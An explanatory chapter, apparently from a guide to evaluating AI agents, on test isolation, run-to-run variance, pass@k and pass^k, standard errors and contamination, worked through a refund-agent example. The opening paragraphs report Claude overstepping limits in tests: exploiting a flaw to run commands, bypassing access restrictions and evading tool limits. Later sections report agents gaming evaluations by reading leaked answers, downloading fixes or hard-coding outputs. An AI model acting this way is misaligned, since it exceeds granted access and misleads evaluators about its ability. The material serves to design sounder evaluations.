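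Agents can also do harm while being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

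The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connected, its normal practice in cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the usual cyber safeguards were off and that the institute has since changed its practice.

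The rate of nine in 43 comes from a hacking exercise, so it doesn't show how often a refund agent would cause trouble. The October cases are closer to ordinary use because they happened partly in day-to-day work at Anthropic, and an office agent might also submit a form or get around a download limit while trying to finish its task.

Evaluators also need to verify that an environment is offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed a group of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026. A wider scan of about 481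 million transcripts then found no other cases as severe.

At the start of every run, the refund team can test whether the agent's container is isolated. A script in the container tries to reach several outside addresses by different routes, and the evaluation harness stops the run if any address responds. Model calls can go through a single gateway that connects only to the model's provider. The network should block all other traffic using rules enforced outside the container, where the agent can't change them.

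This team can fairly easily choose a frozen environment over a live one, because a live test of `issue_refund` would send real money to real cards. The simulated shop can record refunds in its own database and answer courier enquiries from saved replies. If the agent looks up a parcel with no saved reply, the harness should mark the trial for review, since the developers may not have foreseen a reasonable request.

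A frozen copy slowly goes out of date, so a separate script can send a few read-only requests to the real courier each week and compare the format of the answers with the saved ones. If the courier introduced a new status, such as "delivered to a neighbour", the team would add it to the shop, write tasks in which the customer never received the parcel, and release a new major version, because the agent would now be working with different data.

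## Random variation and how many trials to run

If the refund team held all these conditions constant and ran Monday's agent again on Tuesday, the agent could easily pass 74 tasks instead of 78. Thursday's score of 83 may therefore have nothing to do with the new prompt. The team needs to know how much its scores vary by chance and how many trials it takes to distinguish a real improvement from that variation.

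### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering the temperature, a sampling setting, makes likely tokens even more likely. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time.

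In practice it doesn't. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why, drawing on work at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A model server handles users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a rounding difference can decide which one is more probable. The refund agent's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

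The simulated customer's replies vary for the same reasons, and differences in server load and time limits add to the variation.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured random variation in scores on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models in two agent harnesses, each at its usual temperature and at 0, and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one harness at its usual temperature, and from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0.

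The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and temperature 0 didn't reduce it for any model in either harness. Temperature 0 did make DeepSWE-preview less capable in the simpler harness, where it solved 20.4% of the tasks, compared with 31.4% at its usual temperature.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose the refund agent makes the right decision 60% of the time on one task and 40% of the time on another. At temperature 0, it might nearly always pass the first and nearly always fail the second. Its results would look more consistent, but the score would depend more on which tasks happened to be in the suite. The team should test at the temperature it uses in production.

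The standard deviation of 1.5 points comes from a benchmark with 500 tasks. In a 100-task suite with the same variation per task, it would be √5 times as large, or about 3.4 points.

### How small differences grow

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that the first token to differ between two runs of the same task usually came within the first 1% of the record. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median position of that token was fifth at the usual temperature and 56th at temperature 0.

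In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. Most early differences are probably harmless, since two runs can use different wording and still make the same repair. But each choice becomes part of the model's later input, so in a long task a small difference has many chances to affect the result.

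*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks in real business software. Most tasks took more than 100 steps, and the score for each is the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent passes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a staff-grievance task three times from the same starting state and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679. On an expense-claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

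Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how much results vary on a typical task. Across four models, however, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by roughly 8 points. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that, across its four tasks, 42% of the configurations finished in some runs but not in others.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

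An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. Suppose the refund agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and a 50% chance on each of the other 50. Its average success rate on a single trial, known as pass@1, is 70%.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds. With three trials, pass@k is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% for the easier tasks and 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% for the harder ones, so the suite's pass@3 is about 94%. Pass^k is the probability that all k trials succeed. With three trials, pass^k is 0.9³ = 72.9% for the easier tasks and 0.5³ = 12.5% for the harder ones, so the suite's pass^3 is about 43%.

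Cubing the average success rate to estimate pass^3 would give 0.7³ ≈ 34%, which is wrong because it assumes that all the tasks are equally hard. The error grows with k. When Sierra introduced pass^k with τ-bench, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%, whereas raising 61% to the eighth power would give 2%. GPT-4o was evidently very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

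The team doesn't know the true success rates, so it has to estimate them. If an agent succeeds in c of m trials at a task, the standard estimates are

pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The team calculates the estimate for each task and then averages over the tasks.

Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five trials at Dana Reyes's task. There are ten possible sets of three trials. Four of these sets contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Five trials are too few, however, to establish that three attempts will always be enough.

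Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 0.8³ ≈ 51%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this method overestimates pass^3 on average, because it can count the same successful trial more than once. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, cubing the rate observed in five trials gives an average estimate of 20%, while the true pass^3 is 12.5%.

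Current models still show large gaps between these measures. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox's benchmark of business workflows, such as refunds.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points on a single trial but by 30 points on the share of tasks solved in every trial. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials, so its main problem is consistency.

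Training can improve consistency without making many more tasks solvable. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version trained by reinforcement learning in ThinkingBox. Training raised pass@1 by about nine points, but the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

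Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same good result every time. Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt and discard the others, as a programmer can after running three proposed fixes. A retailer can't do this with three refunds to Dana. For the refund agent, pass@1 estimates the share of requests that it settles correctly, and pass^3 shows how consistently it treats the same request. Pass@3 is mainly useful to the developers, because it helps them see which tasks the agent can already solve sometimes.

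### Uncertainty about this suite and about similar tasks

When the 70% agent scores 73% in one run, the team can ask how far that score is from the agent's true average on these 100 tasks, or from its average on all refund requests of the same kinds. The second answer is more uncertain, because a different set of 100 tasks might have been easier or harder.

Let n be the number of tasks and m the number of trials at each. The standard error of the score is

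for these tasks: √(s² / mn)

for similar tasks: √((τ² + s² / m) / n)

Here s² is the variance between trials of the same task, averaged over the tasks. A task with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), so s² = (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. The term τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. The rates are 90% and 50%, each 20 points from the average, so τ² = 0.2² = 0.04. These values give the following standard errors, in percentage points.

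| Trials per task | These 100 tasks | Similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. With one trial per task, a score of 70% is therefore compatible with a true rate between about 61% and 79% on similar tasks.

The left-hand column is enough for a regression suite, which tests only these particular tasks. The right-hand column applies to a claim such as "the agent settles 70% of refund requests of these kinds", and assumes that the tasks are a random sample of such requests. If the developers chose unusually difficult cases, neither column measures the resulting bias. More trials won't remove that bias or correct a faulty verifier.

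### Why more trials can't replace more tasks

Repeating a task measures the agent's performance on that task more precisely, but doesn't show how it would do on tasks the team never wrote. With 100 tasks, even unlimited trials of each can't bring the standard error for similar tasks below 2.0 points. Running 500 different tasks once each would give almost the same precision, and takes the same number of conversations as running 100 tasks five times each.

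A common mistake is to treat every trial as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent on 20 tasks of varying difficulty, with 20 trials of each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. The incorrect standard error would also keep shrinking as trials were added, even with very few tasks.

The refund tasks have a further problem, because they come from only ten templates. The ten late-return tasks test much the same thing, so an agent that misreads the rule on late returns may fail them all. Statisticians call such groups clusters. With equal clusters, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

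1 + (tasks per cluster − 1) × correlation

If the correlation between the scores of two tasks from the same template is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error for similar tasks with five trials each rises from 2.72 points to 2.72 × √2.8 ≈ 4.6 points. The 100 tasks then give about as precise an estimate as 36 unrelated ones.

Even an unlimited number of tasks from the same ten templates would leave a standard error of about 3.8 points. Using twenty templates with five tasks each would lower it to 3.6 while keeping the total at 100 tasks. The team should therefore spend its next week writing new templates rather than adding tasks to the old ones.

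Clustering also matters in real benchmarks. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled once the calculation accounted for this clustering.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

If the team knew only that Monday's agent passed 78 tasks and Thursday's passed 83, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 100 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 5.6 points

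which is larger than the difference itself. But both versions attempted the same tasks, so the team can compare them task by task. Suppose, as before, that the new version gained eight tasks and lost three. The standard error of the paired difference is

√(8 + 3 − (8 − 3)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 3.3 points

Pairing makes the comparison more precise because a hard task lowers both scores and an easy one raises both. Even so, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +11 points, which includes zero. If each of the 11 tasks that changed was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would happen 23% of the time. The new prompt may well be better, but one run of each version isn't enough to show it.

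Pairing works best with repeated trials. The 70% agent is less consistent than Monday's agent, and two runs of it with no changes would give different results on about 34 of the 100 tasks. Suppose the team compares it with a new version that varies about as much from trial to trial, and that the true improvement has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. Ignoring the templates for now, the standard errors of the difference on similar tasks are as follows.

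| Trials per task | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 5 | 3.8 points | 2.8 points |

With one trial per task, pairing helps only a little because most of the noise comes from random variation between trials. When the team averages five trials per task, a larger share of the remaining noise comes from differences in task difficulty, and pairing removes most of that share.

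Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in a much larger comparison. On most tests, variation between a model's answers to the same question added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of a typical pair of models could detect a difference of about 11 points or more. Pairing and averaging together reduced this threshold to between two and four points.

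Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. For a score of about 80% on 100 tasks, the standard error is four percentage points, so a reader should be sceptical of a lead of less than about eight points.

### Trials needed to detect a 3-point improvement

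Before running anything, the team can calculate how many trials it needs. It has to choose the smallest improvement worth detecting, here three points, and the risks of error it will accept. The usual choices are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of full runs of each version:

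2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the improvement to be detected. With σ = 4.1 points and Δ = 3, the team needs about 30 runs of each version, or 3,000 conversations. On SWE-bench Verified, with σ = 1.5, nine runs are enough to detect a 2-point improvement, but detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

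Those 30 runs would answer the question for these 100 tasks only. To show an improvement on similar tasks, the team can use Miller's formula for the number of independent tasks:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + s² / m + s² / m) / Δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true improvement across tasks, and s² / m appears once for each version. In this example, ω² is 0.1² = 0.01. The team needs about 680 tasks with five trials per task, or about 3,050 with one. Both numbers would be higher if tasks came from shared templates.

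The team probably won't write 680 tasks to test a change of prompt, but it can calculate what its existing suite can detect. With 100 independent tasks and 80% power, it can detect an improvement of about 17 points with one trial per task and about eight points with five. Running the suite once after every change is still worthwhile for catching serious damage. For smaller changes, the team can test several together with more trials, or accept that it is choosing partly on judgment.

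Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, show that a few runs on a single task can rank agents in the wrong order. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran each of six pairings of an agent harness and a model 52 times. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between the harnesses would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing.

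### The best of several runs

A team that runs its suite five times and reports the highest score is reporting its luckiest run. With a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the best of five runs is on average almost five points above the true rate. The 70% agent would appear to score about 75% and to beat an identical agent tested only once.

The same thing happens when developers try ten prompts and keep the one with the highest score. Part of its lead is luck, so they should run the winner again and report only the new result. If none of the ten is really better or worse than the current prompt, the chance that at least one looks significantly different at the 5% level is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%, assuming the comparisons are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore adjusts its significance tests for every comparison made, including any a team might not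 want to report.

Taking the best score can also favour agents that break the rules. Ten of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, for instance by training on the evaluation file. The seven highest scores all came from those ten runs.

Keeping the best of several attempts is a sound method when the team will use the agent that way. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first rejected the programs that broke the rules, then chose the best of three attempts on one set of flights and measured it on another, so luck in the selection didn't bias the final measurement. This reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, even though three attempts were far too few to rank the agents.

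### What to report, including cost

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, is a good model for reporting results. Each agent attempts each of 65 tasks five times. The paper reports the variation between runs, pass@k, pass^5, and paired comparisons with the number of tasks on which each agent did better. Its confidence intervals come from drawing 5,000 random sets of 65 tasks from the original 65, allowing repeats, and recalculating the scores for each set. This method, the bootstrap, works even for measures that have no simple formula. The refund team should apply it by drawing whole templates instead of single tasks, so that related tasks stay together.

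Here is how the team might report the 70% agent, with invented values for the comparison and the cost.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks and trials | 100 tasks from 10 templates, 5 trials each |
| pass@1 | 70% |
| Standard error, these tasks | 1.8 points |
| Standard error, similar tasks, allowing for templates | 4.6 points |
| pass^3 | 43% |
| Change from the previous version, same tasks | +4 points (95% interval −1 to +9) |
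| Versions tried | 6, with all results attached |
| Cost | $0.20 per trial, $0.29 per success |

The cost per success is the total cost divided by the number of successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) specifies that the total must include failed attempts, recovery from errors and the time people spend on review. In the table, 500 trials cost $100 and 350 succeeded, so each success cost 29 cents. If an employee paid $40 an hour had spent an hour checking the results, each success would have cost 40 cents.

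Costs can differ far more than scores do. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job on the same model cost an estimated $0.08 per run in a harness called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of the gap came from how much of the input the provider could reuse from its cache, since it charges less for repeated text. A report should therefore list the harness, provider and prices behind each cost.

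A more expensive agent can be the better choice if it fails less often, because a wrong refund also costs money. Suppose one agent succeeds 70% of the time at $0.20 per conversation, and another succeeds 73% of the time at $0.60. If each failure costs $5 to fix, the first agent costs 0.20 + 0.30 × 5 = $1.70 per conversation and the second costs $1.95. If each failure costs $20, the first costs $6.20 and the second $6.00, so the second is slightly cheaper overall. That advantage depends on a 3-point lead, which the team would need thousands of conversations to confirm.

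## Keeping test material out of training and answers out of reach

More trials make a score more precise, but they don't correct for an agent having practised on the test. Suppose someone at the retailer copied the 100 test tasks into the training set by mistake. The agent would score well in every run and the standard errors would be small, but the scores would be poor evidence of how it handles requests it hasn't seen.

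Contamination occurs when an agent is exposed, in training or during the test, to material that lets it score without the ability being tested. This can happen in four ways, and most controls block only one or two of them.

### Four routes

The text used to pretrain a language model, before any agent training, may contain test tasks or their solutions. Much of that text comes from the web, so it can easily include benchmarks that are public or built from public material.

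Searching an agent's training text for answers would not reveal reinforcement learning on the test tasks or near copies of them. Practising Dana Reyes's case makes the agent more likely to refund only the kettle, even though it never reads the answer. Developers can train on test tasks by accident, since benchmarks such as τ²-bench also come as training environments.

People can also fit an agent to a test without changing the model. If the refund team reads the transcripts of failed test tasks, adds a line to the prompt for each one and runs the suite again, the score rises partly because the prompt now contains hints for these 100 tasks. Coding agents sometimes fit their own work to a test too. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published scientific models, and first ran a pilot with the original code and data. Agents gamed the evaluation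 on five of the 12 pilot tasks. One method was to use test data to choose between models or settings.

Finally, the agent may be able to find the answer during the trial, in a file, a repository's version history, the task description or on the web. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual screening of SWE-bench in which about a third of the successful fixes had the solution in the bug report or its comments.

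Contamination is knowledge of the particular test cases, which won't help the model with real customers because they won't bring those cases. General knowledge doesn't count as contamination, because it is useful outside the test. A model that has read many shops' return policies will probably handle refunds better, and the retailer benefits from that in live use too.

### Splits and the claims they support

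Whether a test task is "new" depends on how much it shares with the training tasks. The table lists five kinds of split, from least to most strict.

| What is new in the test | Example in the refund shop | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Dana's case with another name, date and price | The agent hasn't just memorised particular values |
| Tasks | The same kind of order, but the headphones are unopened | It can handle new cases of a kind it has practised |
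| Templates | An order paid partly by gift card, when no training task had one | It can handle kinds of request it hasn't practised |
| Tools or policy | A 14-day return window, or a refund tool with different inputs | It follows the policy and tool descriptions it is given |
| Environment | An airline's booking desk | Its skills carry over to other office work |

The refund team held out whole templates, each with ten tasks. If it had instead drawn 100 of the 400 tasks at random for the test set, each test task would have shared its template with nearly seven training tasks on average. The chance of a given test task sharing its template with no training tasks would have been less than three in a million.

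The agent could then pass Dana's task without the ability it is meant to test. If the customer has opened one of the items in every task from her template, the agent can learn from the sibling tasks to refund only the other item without asking. It would get the same score as an agent that asks. Holding out whole templates stops this habit from helping, unless two templates test the same rule in different words. Whoever splits the templates should therefore first group them by the rule they test.

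Coding benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 repositories, so a random split would put bugs from the same repository in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole repositories is equivalent to holding out templates.

A stricter split isn't always more useful. The retailer will use this agent in one shop, so the agent doesn't need to score well on airline bookings. The retailer also needs to know how the agent handles the 30 kinds of case it practised, since customers will bring those too. The team could generate fresh tasks from the training templates and report the agent's score on them separately. If the agent passes 92% of these tasks and 83% of the held-out suite, the team knows roughly how much worse it does on unfamiliar requests.

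### Gains in one environment, and in four others

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far training carries over when the whole environment changes. The study used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and five text environments: WebShop, where the agent buys products; SearchQA, where it answers questions with a search engine; ALFWorld, where it does household chores; BabyAI, a grid world; and TextCraft, a game about crafting items. The researchers trained each model in one environment with Group Relative Policy Optimization, tested it in all five, and averaged eight trials per task.

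Within an environment, the agents improved greatly even on tasks they had not practised. After training only on the easier WebShop tasks, the 7B model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The gains carried over much less to other environments, as the 7B model's scores show.

| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
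| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 7B model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.44 points in the others. The 3B model gained about 51 and 3.32. Each model has 20 pairings of a training environment with an unseen one, and the score fell in 12 of the 40 pairings across the two models.

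Transfer was best where the environments required similar skills. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. The agent had learned to search for the key details, whereas the untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search bar. Transfer was worst from BabyAI, where training lowered the same model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's learned dependence on the list of valid actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

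Training can carry over better when the tools stay the same. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 3,500 synthetic command-line environments and tested them on separate Terminal-Bench suites. They had discarded more than 70% of the original collection, mostly for faults such as weak verifiers, and added a penalty for repetitive loops. These changes increased the average gain from reinforcement learning by 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 106% on an easier suite. The researchers suggest that the training mainly teaches habits, such as checking a result before finishing, that help the model combine commands it already knows.

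The two studies are compatible, because a command line works much the same way in training and in the test, while WebShop and BabyAI have little in common. Both studies used fairly small models, and larger ones may transfer more. Even so, the refund team's held-out score is evidence about refunds in this shop, but hardly any about an airline's booking desk.

### What models remember of SWE-bench

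SWE-bench's source repositories are public and contain the official fixes. To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task. GPT-5 had the task's description, fix and tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged whether the answers contained task details that GPT-5 hadn't supplied.

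All three models reproduced the official fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the fix and the description from only a task's ID, including the exact line numbers of the change. These are the strongest examples from a determined search, so they don't show how many tasks the models had memorized. On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

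OpenAI also found a case where memory probably helped a model pass. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning contained the detail that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common such memories are. Experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without giving it the code, and judged whether its answers included details it hadn't been given. Every model recalled something specific on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

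The 18% is better evidence of memorisation than the 65%, which includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function. A model might also guess those from general knowledge of the software. In an earlier study cited in *Cross-Context Verification*, models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the parts near the bug, without changing the program's behaviour or the bug itself. Scores fell by between 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 14.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. They tested the Gemini model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording caused very little. In one disguised Django task, the agent needed 217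 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise, whereas its score on the older tasks had dropped by 11.2 points. This supports the memorisation explanation, but less strongly than it seems to, because the newer set is small. The disguise cost GPT-5.4-mini about a quarter of its passes on the older tasks, and a similar loss on the newer ones would be only four or five tasks, too few to detect reliably. Part of the drop on the older tasks may also come from losing useful familiarity with the code, since a programmer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if everything in it were renamed.

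### The Avalon-M1 audit

The best evidence on answers within reach during a trial comes from a training run described in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained teams of agents in 147 environments and audited the transcripts every one to three days. They searched for suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the scoring files, and for large groups of trials with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the best three submissions in each environment to see what each one did.

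The audit led to 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many addressed crashes, grading errors and other problems unrelated to leaks, but 60 environments had returned some form of the reference answer to the agent. The answer appeared most often in feedback, error messages or other data attached to a tool's result. SWE-rebench V2, an open collection of coding tasks, listed every hidden test by name after a failed submission.

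Other open environments exposed the solution through version control. SWE-Gym supplied the repository's full history, including the later official fix. In SWE-smith, the bug was an uncommitted change, so an agent could display it with one command and restore the correct code with another. In 519 of the 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the finished implementation was still on another branch.

Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the repositories so that agents could not reach anything later than the task, and agents then used the web instead. In one audit, agents downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 trials in an environment called OpenSWE. Those trials scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from trials with such downloads.

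The researchers couldn't disconnect every environment from the internet, because some tasks require installing packages. Instead, they built a proxy, a server outside the agent's sandbox that checks every web request against a list of permitted sites, paths and request types. The environment switches to stricter rules after setup and before the agent's first command. The proxy can also log requests without blocking them, which shows what a rule would break but doesn't protect the current run.

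Such rules take work to maintain, and permitted sites can still contain the answer. For tasks in the Go programming language, the public package server also offered later versions of the repository the agent was supposed to fix. The refund agent has no web access, but its developers should check what `search_policy` can find. If they keep notes on the test tasks in the same document store as the policy, the agent can look up the answers with a permitted tool.

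Blocking web access doesn't remove answers the model memorized in training. In one environment, agents bet on past cricket matches and won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by the betting odds. This could mean the model had memorized some of the results.

These findings come from one team's training run, where shortcuts earned rewards, so agents may take shortcuts less often in a test. But many of these environments are public, and a benchmark built from one without similar repairs will have the same leaks.

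### Private tasks and canary strings

A private test set keeps tasks and answers off the web, so models can't learn them from public pages. OpenAI recommends this approach and cites its GDPVal benchmark, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work. The company acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, replacing 100 tasks written by hand would cost $20,000 to $200,000.

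Every trial also sends the task to whoever runs the model. If the refund team uses an outside provider, that provider receives Dana's request, the policy and the order, so the team should check whether its contract forbids training on this data. The verifier and the expected answer can stay on the team's own machines. Keeping the tasks private doesn't protect against repeated tuning either, because the people who tune the agent usually have access to the tasks.

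A canary string is a long random code that developers put in every file of a benchmark. Companies that train models can search their data for the code and remove any document that contains it. Testers can also ask a model to complete the code. If the model completes it correctly, it has almost certainly seen at least one of the files.

Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but they work only if the companies filter their data carefully. Filtering also misses copies that lack the string, such as a forum post that discusses a task. Canary strings would help little with SWE-bench, because the official fixes are in the original repositories, whose programmers had no reason to add a string.

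### Generated variants and recent tasks

If a program generates new variants for each run, an agent can't succeed by remembering particular answers, as long as the variants change what the answer depends on. In one Avalon-M1 environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The sample programs were public, so the environment graded each compiler on copies of them with different variable names and spacing.

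One agent ran an existing compiler on the samples and stored the results in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the agent scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. When the researchers also changed how numbers were written in the programs and added unnecessary brackets, the table failed 98.6% of the time. They consider writing new programs for each test the only complete solution.

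Changing Dana's name and the kettle's price has the same weakness, because the correct decision doesn't change. Some variants should have unopened headphones, so that the agent has to refund both items. The developers then need a program that works out the correct outcome for each variant, and a person to check a sample. Variants also differ in difficulty, which adds noise unless every agent gets the same ones.

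Disguising existing tasks, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids writing new ones but makes each trial more expensive. Their agents used 2.4 to 3.6 times as many input tokens on the fully disguised tasks.

Another option is to use tasks newer than the model. SWE-rebench regularly adds recent bugs, and fixes written after a model's training ended can't be in its training data. But the training cut-off has to be accurate, and an agent with web access can still look up the fix. A new bug may also closely resemble an old one.

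Recent tasks are also limited in number and variety, and they have to be replaced often. Each new model has a later training cut-off, so tasks that were too recent for the old model's training data may be in the new model's. Scores from different months therefore come from different tasks. The refund team has a good supply of material in last month's customer conversations, which were never public, but somebody still has to turn them into tasks and decide the correct outcomes.

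### Searching for overlap

A team that has the training data can search it for test tasks. The refund team can compare the customer briefs, orders and required final states of its 300 training tasks with those of the 100 test tasks, and read the closest pairs. This takes little effort, but it finds similar text more easily than similar reasoning. The team also can't search the underlying model's training data if the provider doesn't publish it.

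*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) infers a model's exposure to test material from its answers. It first tests whether the model has seen a repository. To do this, it picks short pieces of code that are hard to guess from context and appear repeatedly in that repository but rarely elsewhere. It then gives the model the beginning of each piece and counts how often the model produces the exact next word.

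For example, suppose a model that had not been trained on the repository would get each answer right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting at least eight out of 20 right would be about 0.0004, so eight correct answers are strong evidence that a model was trained on the repository. The next step is to check whether the official fix was still in the repository just before the model's training cut-off. If it was, the model was probably trained on the fix too.

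Wu and colleagues tried this on three open models whose training data they knew. Given one contaminated and one clean task, the method would rank them correctly about 90% of the time. It misses fixes that programmers removed before the cut-off, which Wu and colleagues estimate happened in about 10% of cases. It also shows only that a model was probably trained on the fixed code, not that it memorized it.

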